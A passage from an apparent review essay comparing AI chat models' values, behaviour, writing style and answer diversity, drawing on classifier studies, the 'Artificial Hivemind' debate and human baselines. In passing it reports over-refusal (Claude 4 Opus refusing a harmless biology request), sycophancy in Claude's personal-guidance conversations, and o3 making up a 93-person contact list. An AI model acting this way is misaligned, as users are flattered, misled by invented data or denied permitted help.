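The scoring depends heavily on Claude, which supplied the list of values, most of the requests and the range of answers for each. A judge from another company might have scored the replies differently. When Zhang and colleagues had three models check OpenAI's replies against OpenAI's published rules, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't settle why companies' models favour different values, but they name pretraining data, fine-tuning data and written specifications as possible sources.

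### Ratings of behaviour in conversation

Dilemmas are rare in everyday use, so ratings of longer, more ordinary conversations are a useful check. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations with ten models. A model judge scored them on 809 measures of behaviour that might help or harm a user. Experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched the judge's 83.3% of the time.

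The models were much closer in being helpful, with a spread of 15.9 percentage points, than in avoiding harmful behaviour, with a spread of 38.6. One unusually bad model could account for much of the larger spread, but a gap of that size would still matter to users. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which models that were similarly inclined to help set different limits. The ten models shared a weakness in supporting users' own learning, where they did worst. They showed the desirable behaviours 45.9% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones only 16.3% of the time.

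Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' ranking shifted with the age of the simulated user, the benchmark and the weight given to each measure. A single model's behaviour can also shift with the topic. Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A tester who asked one model about careers and another about faith could therefore mistake the effect of the topic for a difference in character.

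Users often complain about narrower traits. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026) tested one user's complaint that Claude Opus 5.5 was condescending. It used about 3,000 pairs of final messages from twelve models working as agents. With the models' names removed, a judge called Jev picked the more condescending message in each pair. Claude Opus 5.5 was judged the most condescending of the twelve and GPT-6.2 Sol the least.

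More condescending models also tended to rank higher on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The correlation was 0.57, but with twelve models and a p-value of 0.052, it may be chance. When micjm had Jev judge confidence separately, confidence didn't rise with leaderboard position, which counts against the idea that voters like confident answers and Jev mistook confidence for condescension. More capable models may instead condescend more, in which case part of what looks like a company's house style is a by-product of ability.

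### Recognising the model behind a text

Evidence that the models are distinct comes from classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

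Sun and colleagues then removed one kind of information after another to find out what the classifier was using. These are its scores for the five chat models when they trained and tested it on altered replies:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only (headings, lists, bold type) | 73.1% |
| Replies paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
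| Replies translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Replies summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to tell the models apart. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four. The models also remained recognisable after paraphrase and translation, which replace most of the words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. However, a paraphrase usually keeps a reply's length, level of detail and order of points, any of which could identify the model. Reducing the reply to a one-paragraph summary removes much of this information, and accuracy falls by almost 40 points. It stays well above chance, so some difference in content probably remains.

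The classifier also worked on prompts unlike those used to train it. In a parallel test with four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues trained it on replies to largely artificial prompts, and it then identified which model had written replies to real users' messages 90% to 92% of the time. It was much worse at separating models from the same family, scoring 59.8% on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would score 25%. It detected little difference when one model's words were sampled in different ways, which suggests it was responding to something learned in training.

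Models learn some of their distinguishing habits in pretraining. The classifier could tell the base versions of the four open models apart 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the finished assistants. Using layout alone, it scored 38.5% on the base models and 77.7% on the assistants. Post-training therefore seems to have given these models new distinguishing habits, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it simply makes models alike. However, the comparison is imperfect because the base models were continuing web text while the assistants were answering questions.

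The chat models Sun and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so their figures may not hold for the models now on sale. Their classifier isn't the only evidence for the finding, though. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), which takes up the question for models that handle images as well as text, cites several other studies in which a text's style revealed its source even after paraphrase or translation.

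### How a small difference can be reliable

As with questionnaire scores, a difference can reliably distinguish two models and still be small. Suppose model A's answers average 50 on a warmth scale and model B's average 52. Each model's individual answers vary around its average with a standard deviation of 4, while different people's averages on the same scale have a standard deviation of 15.

The best way to guess which model wrote an answer is to say B if it scores above 51 and A if it scores below. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of being right with the average of $n$ answers is

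$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{4/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where 1 is the distance from either model's average to the cut-off, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve lying below $z$ standard deviations above its centre. For one answer, $z$ is 0.25 and the guess is right 60% of the time. Averaging 100 answers shrinks the random variation to 0.4, so $z$ becomes 2.5 and the guess is right more than 99% of the time. Nothing about the models has changed. They are still 2 points apart, about an eighth of the standard deviation among people, and nobody would say that two people so close together had different characters.

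Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 97% of the time from a single reply, but a reply contains hundreds of words, and each word, heading and list is a small piece of evidence. A hundred independent features that each differ as slightly as A and B would also allow a correct guess more than 99% of the time. Real features overlap, so it would take more of them. Many of these features, such as how often a model uses "the", have nothing to do with character.

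Another of Sun and colleagues' experiments shows that models can be both recognisable and similar. They added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, and trained classifiers that each left one model out. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Most of Claude's and Gemini's replies were also attributed to ChatGPT when those models were left out, although the full classifier could identify all three models' replies almost perfectly. Each classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so the results show which model is most similar to the missing one, but not how similar it is.

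Classifier accuracy can still be evidence against the strongest version of the likeness claim, because it falls when models become nearly interchangeable. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. The classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%, when guessing would score 50%. For any two of the five commercial models, it was right at least 97% of the time, so although those models may be alike in other ways, they don't write as if they had been trained on the same set of examples.

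Elo rankings like micjm's have the same weakness as classifiers because they respond to how consistent a difference is as well as how big it is. If a judge compared one answer from A with one from B and always picked the warmer, B would win about 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 100 Elo points. If each model's answers had a standard deviation of only 1, B would win 92% of the time and the gap would be about 430 points, although B would be no warmer than before. Also, some model always ranks first, and the most condescending of twelve models might hardly ever condescend. This is why micjm treats whether models are condescending in general as a separate question.

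*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports both kinds of finding. It gives each model its own behavioural profile and reports that the models' default personas cluster together. Zhang and colleagues' value scores and ImpactBench's percentages don't include human scores for comparison, which would show whether such a cluster is tight enough to count as one character.

### Settings that create or hide differences

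A company can change how a model behaves without retraining it, usually through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. In the company's app, the model receives the company's own system prompt, often with notes from the user's earlier chats. Researchers mostly send requests from their own software through a programming interface (API), where they can write their own system prompt or leave it out. The character that users complain about in an app may therefore differ from the one that researchers measure.

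Apps may also let users choose a personality. Shape of AI, a guide to the design of AI products, lists Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd among the options for GPT-5. Comparing the Cynic with another company's default would reveal a large difference, but comparing the Cynic with the Listener might reveal one just as large within a single model. Giving rival models identical instructions can make them look more alike than they are, though simple instructions have little effect. When Sun and colleagues told the four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and an instruction to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Those instructions concerned length and layout, and a long system prompt about tone might have a larger effect.

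Some differences in behavior come from software around the model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet did, including a harmless one for a plan to study synthetic biology. They attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. Opus therefore seems more cautious to users, but the two models could behave the same way without the filter.

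Even a model's name may not identify which version a study tested. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring personality traits in replies, recalls concerns about an experimental version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between models' answers. That version's replies were wordy and full of emoji. Another release under the same name could write differently, so ratings of the experimental version may not apply to it.

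A slight habit can grow stronger over a long conversation, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues from. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes models working towards shared goals over many weeks. OpenAI's o3 spent much of that time on spreadsheets, including a list of 93 contacts that it had made up, while Gemini designed an art exhibition and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on a game. But this was one o3 in one project, so we can't tell whether o3 is prone to this or got stuck once. Long conversations could also make models more alike, if they pick up the tone of the person they are talking to.

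The effect of language is harder to judge because Sun and colleagues' test with Chinese used translated replies, which don't show how the models would have answered someone writing in Chinese. If most of a company's fine-tuning examples are in English, its assistant's manner could be weaker or different in other languages, and two models that seem alike in English might differ in Korean. Testing one model in both languages, or through both the app and the API, would show how much its scores vary when the model stays the same. If two companies' models differ by no more than that, the difference is poor evidence that they have separate characters.

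## Comparing answers to the same prompt

People often ask assistants for things that have no single right answer, such as a slogan, a bedtime story or a name for a cat. If every company's model suggests the same thing, users will feel they are talking to one assistant, even if a classifier can tell the models' writing apart. Researchers measure this overlap by giving many models the same open-ended prompts and calculating how similar the answers are. How much similarity they find depends largely on what they compare the answers with.

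### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They used GPT-4o to select those that allowed several good answers, and called the resulting 26,070 prompts Infinity-Chat. More than half are requests for creative writing. Others are requests for ideas, explanations or the consequences of an imaginary event.

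The main experiment used 100 of these prompts, after people had checked that they were open-ended. More than 70 models each answered every prompt 50 times. The main analysis covers 25 of these models, or 125,000 answers. The sampling was fairly random, with the temperature set to 1 and only the least likely continuations ruled out. The similarity scores came from an OpenAI embedding model.

Each model's answers to the same prompt were often very similar. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar to each other, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max had the highest average, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2.

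Some models used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Because Alibaba made both, this match is weak evidence that models from different companies are alike.

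The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a larger one of answers that compared time to a river and a smaller one of answers that compared it to a weaver.

They leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, fine-tuning, memorised text and contamination with other models' outputs as possibilities. Another of their experiments bears on preference training. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, then compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model that prefers one of several equally good answers could teach a language model to give only that one. But part of the drop in agreement is arithmetic. When the human ratings are nearly equal, they vary too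 little to correlate strongly with the scores, even if the reward model is no worse at judging those answers.

### A stricter baseline

Two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike whoever writes them, so comparing their similarity of 0.8 with 0.1 for unrelated pairs is too easy a test. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its unrelated pairs are "not a matched baseline".

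In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, for example when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. They used the original answers from 43 open-weight models, supplied by Jiang's team, and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped answers with similar embeddings. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and labelled each answer's main idea.

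| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but some of it remains unexplained. Even with a sampling method meant to add variety, 61.2% of the original same-prompt pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

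That remaining gap is mainly evidence that individual models repeat themselves. The 61.2% comes from comparing each model's answers with its own other answers, while the pairs with different ideas come from many models' pooled answers. For similarity between models, the closest comparison is between the new baseline and the original averages of 0.71 to 0.82, the lowest of which is barely above that baseline. Suppose two answers score 0.70 when their ideas differ and 0.85 when they match. An average of 0.71 would then mean that two models had the same idea about 7% of the time, and an average of 0.82 would mean 80%. The real scores vary too much for an exact conversion, but the example shows that a small difference in averages can reflect a large difference in how often models share an idea.

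A fixed similarity threshold also means different things for different prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers by embedding, the typical similarity between different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another. The scores also aren't very good at detecting shared ideas. Given one pair of answers with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, the matching pair scored higher only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people's judgements of how similar two answers are had a correlation of just 0.40 with embedding similarity.

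The new baseline may be too strict for questions about character. It is made from models' answers, so any manner that all models share would raise the baseline and not show up in the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts scored about 0.11 whether they came from one model or two, so a shared style adds little to the score when the topics differ. They say that only a comparison with people could show whether it raises the score when the topic is the same.

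Another way to separate the prompt from the models is to compare stories written for very similar prompts. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, analysed 51,240 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Instead of embeddings, he used 213 features of the stories, such as who narrates, how the conflict ends and whether events appear in order. He measured the distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, $D_{\text{same}}$, and for closely matched prompts, $D_{\text{matched}}$, then calculated

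$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The result was 0.41, meaning that stories written for the same prompt were 41% closer. But a prompt that asks for a betrayed narrator will produce betrayed narrators from any writer, and a similar prompt may not. To allow for this, Sedaghat Payam left out the features most closely related to each prompt, and the result barely changed. That check was weak because it removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt. Stories by people would have helped here too, but he couldn't use the ones in the collection because its creators had derived the prompts from them.

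### How common the river is

The claim about two clusters of time metaphors did not hold up, although the models agreed even more than it suggests. A two-dimensional chart can show only a small part of the differences between long lists of numbers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, it captured 25% to 41% of the variation. They therefore had a model note what each answer compared time to, using 2,150 of the original answers and 750 new ones from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

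The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% and 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors to choose from, which is why the new answers included more sculptors, thieves and weavers. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% used the thief, the next most common.

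Models also agree more about time than about most topics. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other subjects and measured how often the most common idea appeared. It made up about 72% of answers for "change" and 68% for time, but only 41% for love and 23% for nature. (The figure for time is lower than 80.5% because here two river metaphors could count as different ideas if they made different points.) Since models that mostly agree about time can disagree a good deal about nature, strong agreement on a single prompt is a poor guide to how alike they are overall.

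### Counting models among the closest answers

*Artificial Hivemind* also tests whether the most similar answers to a prompt come from one model or several. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, found the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. If each model gave its own distinct answer, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

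Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this figure needs an upper reference point as well. If the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 closest answers would be like 50 drawn at random from the 1,250. The chance that such a draw misses a particular model, which wrote 50 of the answers, is about 12.5%. The expected number of models is therefore

$$25 \times \left(1 - \frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right) \approx 25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$$

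The observed count of eight is closer to 1 than to 22, so the models' answers mix, but the models are far from interchangeable. This reading is rough because the closest answers are not a random draw. A model that gives almost the same wording 50 times can fill the whole list by itself, even if every other model expresses the same idea in other words. Closely related models among the 25, such as the two Qwen models with the identical motto, instead raise the count. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

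### Comparing models with people

The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that choose it nine times in ten are reflecting how people talk if people would choose it about as often. If only two in ten people would, the models have become much less varied than the people whose writing they were trained on. To find out how often people choose it, researchers need to give them the same prompts under the same conditions.

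Such answers have become hard to collect. Researchers usually recruit people through websites that pay them to complete tasks, and many of these people now have a chatbot write their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in summer 2025 to answer survey questions about drones and recorded what they typed and pasted. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of cases on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% on another, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

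It is difficult to stop participants from using chatbots to write their answers. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, chatbot use fell but the answers got worse. On Prolific, they politely asked 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, though few people had used it without the request. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Any chatbot answers left in the human group make it look more like the models, so they are more likely to hide a difference between people and models than to create one.

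*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) has one of the few matched human baselines. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people from Prolific and to seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Respondents listed unusual uses for an object such as a fork, produced a chain of associations from a starting word, and named ten words that were as unrelated as possible. The scores below are average distances between different respondents' answers (1 minus the embedding similarity), so a higher score means more variety.

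| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on all three tests, though individually they scored about as high for originality. Wenger and Kenett checked whether wording explained the gap by keeping only one-word uses for the objects. The distances rose to 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people, so the gap shrank by roughly half but remained clear. The researchers also compared their volunteers with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The earlier groups varied a little more on one test and a little less on the other two, so chatbot use probably didn't distort the human results much.

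They also found that five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441 on the unusual-uses test, compared with 0.445 for the models from different companies. Changing companies seems to have added almost no variety. However, five models are too few to rule out a modest difference, and all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Stories are closer to what people ask assistants for. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in reply to writing prompts. They chose pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other, and gave the same 44 prompts to ten models. Judges read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model and the other two came from a person and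 a different model, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

People's stories were also closer to the models' stories than to each other. In the few cases where judges compared a person's story with another person's and a model's, they chose the model's as the closer match 73% of the time. An automated comparison of all the stories gave a similar figure of 69%. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that models write a kind of average story. Imagine the human stories as points around a circle, with the model's story at the centre. For any given point, the centre is closer than a randomly chosen other point two times out of three, because the other point is nearer only if it lies within 60 degrees on either side. A model's stories can therefore resemble everyone's a little and still have none of the variety found in a group of people's stories.

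The forum stories may be more varied than typical human ones, because each had at least 100 votes from readers, who may favour surprise. The human baseline in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) keeps duplicate answers, and removing them would have made people look more original than they are. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison of one model's consistency over two runs with the agreement between two people. A fair test of likeness between models compares the similarity between different models with the similarity between different people, as Wenger and Kenett did.

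One objection is that people differ in age, language and upbringing, while a model has no background to draw on. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tried to make up for this by giving models personas based on each human writer's age, education, income, politics and other details. Some personas wrote in the person's native language before translating into English. The paper concluded that models can't simulate human diversity.

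### Asking for something less obvious

If models know other metaphors for time, a different prompt might elicit them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to avoid clichés and one that told it to answer as a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied on average, both within each model and across the whole pool. With the poet prompt, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The number of different ideas rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4.0 per topic, an increase that could be due to chance.

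The rewordings made each model's own answers more varied but did much less to separate the models from each other. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each model's answers to find its typical answer, then measured how far apart those typical answers were. Only one rewording moved them further apart, by 4%, while the other four brought them 3% to 12% closer. However, a different measure, which counts the ways the typical answers differ, rose by 7% to 26%.

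*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. Asked for a book that would change the user's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73 times in 100. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second choice, much as Schwitzgebel's four models switched from the octopus to crows and ravens. Answers varied more when he gave a model specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with.

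Wenger and Kenett found that instructions to be imaginative raised the average distance between models' lists of unusual uses from 0.459 to 0.503. A stronger version, which also promised the model $200 for the best score, raised it to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people's lists. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the increase may come from models reacting differently to any unusual instruction. These distances also grow when each model's answers become more random, even if its typical answers don't change.

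The original *Artificial Hivemind* paper argued that developers would need to change how they train models, because one alternative sampling method had failed to produce much variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and prompting does make each model's answers more varied. The revised paper describes training as one part of a wider solution. Neither side's experiments compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning made the answers less varied in the first place. Testing this for the river metaphor would require running the metaphor experiments on base models.

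### The same idea in a different manner

A river metaphor can be consoling, gloomy or playful, and two models that both choose it may sound nothing alike. Schaeffer and colleagues' figures for time suggest that this happens. They measured the spread of the answers as an average embedding distance, which divides exactly into two parts:

$$Q_{\text{all}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

The first part is the variation among each model's own answers, and the second is the variation between the models' typical answers. For time, the total was 0.301, with 0.144 within models and 0.157 between them. Differences between models made up more than half of the variation, even though four in five answers on this topic mentioned a river. If the models had been interchangeable, that share would have been close to zero.

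Some of those differences are only in format. Three of the four Gemini models usually offered a choice of several metaphors, while the OpenAI models never did. But offering a choice is also a small part of a model's manner, and counting river metaphors misses it. The pattern also appears outside metaphors. In *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), each model's replies to the same message were more similar to each other than to other models' replies.

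The ideas in an answer reveal more about character when the prompt asks for a judgement. In Collier's experiment, 98% of the answers that named an investment for $10,000 recommended an index fund. That could reflect shared caution, which is part of the assistant character people describe. But many financial advisers would recommend the same thing, so the models may just have learned the same standard advice. Emily Wenger told AlgorithmWatch that we expect models to be alike in some ways, such as keeping to the facts. Agreement on a question where sensible people disagree would be better evidence of shared values.

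Researchers could also make the reverse mistake and overlook a shared personality because the ideas differ. Two assistants could suggest different holidays, one in Portugal and one in Japan, but present them in the same tidy list with the same cheerful offer to plan the details. A user would recognise the same personality, which a count of ideas would miss. To separate manner from ideas, researchers could take only the river metaphors from several models, add some written by people, and have readers rate their tone without knowing who wrote them. If the models' metaphors were closer to each other in tone than the human ones were, the likeness would be in manner, because all the metaphors would share the same idea.

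## Comparing separate features of writing, and how they have changed since 2023

A single similarity score combines some features of writing and misses others, so Ziliang Qiu, Renfen Hu, Yi Ding and Ted Underwood used 25 separate measures in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They tracked each measure from 2024 to 2026, a period in which other researchers had found models converging.

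### What makes two answers seem alike

To find out which features people notice, Qiu and colleagues took 90 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat prompts and edited some of them to vary the layout without changing the content. Three of the eight participants rated each pair for overall likeness, from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written and laid out).

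Meaning and form both affected the overall ratings, but meaning mattered more. Its correlation with overall likeness was 0.71 after allowing for form, compared with 0.33 for form after allowing for meaning.

In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is (a row of points joined in a line). The first was a long article with headings and sections on properties and uses, and the second was a short explanation whose definition contradicted its own example. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but the raters gave them 2 out of 5 overall, with 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

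Matching layout may also make different answers seem alike. Qiu and colleagues prepared three pairs of answers that differed somewhat in content but had the same kinds of headings, bullet points, bold type, and opening and closing phrases. People rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, but as equally or slightly more similar overall (2.1 to 2.6, compared with 2.1). Three pairs are too few to measure the effect precisely.

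Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.14 with those for form, which could be chance. The ratings for form correlated most strongly with whether both answers used a list or neither did (0.59). The ratings for meaning correlated most strongly with a measure that compares answers sentence by sentence (0.61), although 90 pairs are too few to be sure that it works better than embeddings. Users who say that all assistants sound the same may therefore be reacting partly to layout, which the embedding studies hardly measured.

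### Shared and individual features

Qiu and colleagues used 18 models in their main comparison. Fifteen were open models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model answered 279 prompts at least 30 times. They first removed instructions such as "write in bullet points" from the prompts, because those instructions would have made the layouts match.

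For each feature, they calculated N, the score introduced earlier, which is 0 when two models' answers are as far apart as random answers from the whole collection and 1 when they are as close as two answers from one model. For embeddings, the average distance is 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within one model, which gives

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} \approx 0.91$$

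so, compared with random pairs, two models' answers are almost as close in overall meaning as one model's. Another measure records whether an answer opens with a stock remark such as "Great question!" or "Certainly!". Its distances are the shares of pairs in which one answer has such an opening and the other doesn't:

$$N = \frac{0.357 - 0.324}{0.357 - 0.068} \approx 0.11$$

On this feature, answers from two models differ almost as often as random answers do. The table shows these measures and some of the others.

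| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.80 |
| Mix of emotions expressed | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.80 |
| Whether it uses a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 |
| Exact wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
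| Whether it uses headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.11 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

By this measure, the models are mostly alike in general content, the emotions they express, and the kinds of words and grammar they use. They differ more in length, exact wording, range of vocabulary, and use of headings and bold type. They differ most in whether they open with a pleasantry or close with an offer of more help.

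*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also reports that when models tried to reproduce the style of existing texts, they generally shifted it in similar directions, although some stayed very close to the original.

### Reading N with care

N depends on how much a feature varies with the prompt. A poem about grief and a recipe differ greatly in meaning whoever writes them, so random pairs are far apart and N is high. Random pairs are the easy baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. N understates the effect of changing models, since answers from two models are 74% further apart in embedding distance than two answers from one model.

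The mix of emotions is one of the few measures that bear directly on a mild or cheerful character, but it raises the same difficulty. Its N of 0.80 does not establish that all the models have the same temperament, because much of the emotion in an answer comes from its topic, and answers from different models are nearly twice as far apart as answers from one model.

For habits that don't depend on the prompt, N has the opposite problem. Suppose each model uses stock openings at its own rate, whatever the question. In a collection from 18 models, 17 out of 18 random pairs involve two different models, so the distance between random pairs is almost the same as the distance between models. N will be close to 0 even if the models' rates differ only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are a poor upper limit for such features, and they also report the distances.

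The distances show that models differ in whether they begin answers with a stock opening. Two answers from the same model differ on this about 7% of the time, compared with 32% for answers from different models. Still, answers from different models match about two times out of three.

The comparison also includes models up to two years apart. Most of the 18 are small, and the three commercial models are light versions of larger ones. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure these features in people's answers, so their figures don't show whether assistants vary less than human writers do.

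### Falling distance between companies' models

The main evidence that models are converging over time comes from Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026). *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and listed unusual uses for ten objects in the Alternate Uses Task, one of the tests Wenger and Kenett had given to people and models.

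Patel and colleagues divided the releases into nine periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different companies within each period. For unusual uses, the average fell from about 0.50 in the first period to under 0.40 in the last. For the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of that drop occurred from 2025 onwards.

They then fitted a straight line to each trend. The slopes were −0.0139 per period for unusual uses and −0.0017 for Infinity-Chat, which amount to total falls of about 0.11 and 0.013 over eight steps. To stop companies with many models from dominating, they recalculated the lines 1,000 times, picking one model at random from each company in each period, and every line sloped downwards.

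The direction therefore doesn't depend on which model represents each company. It could still depend on the prompts, especially for unusual uses, where there were only ten objects. The earliest periods also contain few models, so each of those models has a large effect on the slope.

Longer lists, rather than more similar ideas, may explain the large fall in the unusual-uses test. Patel and colleagues turned each complete list into a single embedding, so if newer models write longer lists, the embeddings could be more similar even if the individual ideas are no more alike. In the same way, the average heights of two large groups of people are usually closer than those of two small groups. Comparing the ideas one by one would show whether this happened.

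Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't separate similarity between models from repetition within a model. Like the spread of the time metaphors, the embedding distance between two models is the distance between answers from the same model plus the gap between the two models' typical answers. If the distance within each model falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the gap stays at 0.20, the distance between the models falls from 0.40 to 0.30, even though their typical answers are as far apart as before.

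Much of this distance comes from variation among each model's own answers. In the table above, the embedding distance is 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them, which leaves only 0.075 for the gap between typical answers. Part of the decline that Patel and colleagues found may therefore come from each model becoming more repetitive.

### Growing differences in wording and manner

Qiu and colleagues had many answers from each model, so they could separate variation within models from differences between them. They compared the 15 open models by year and found that newer models were more consistent in their own answers on most features. The distance within models changed clearly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. Newer models also differed more from each other on many features. The distance between models changed clearly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

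Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues. Other measures moved in different directions:

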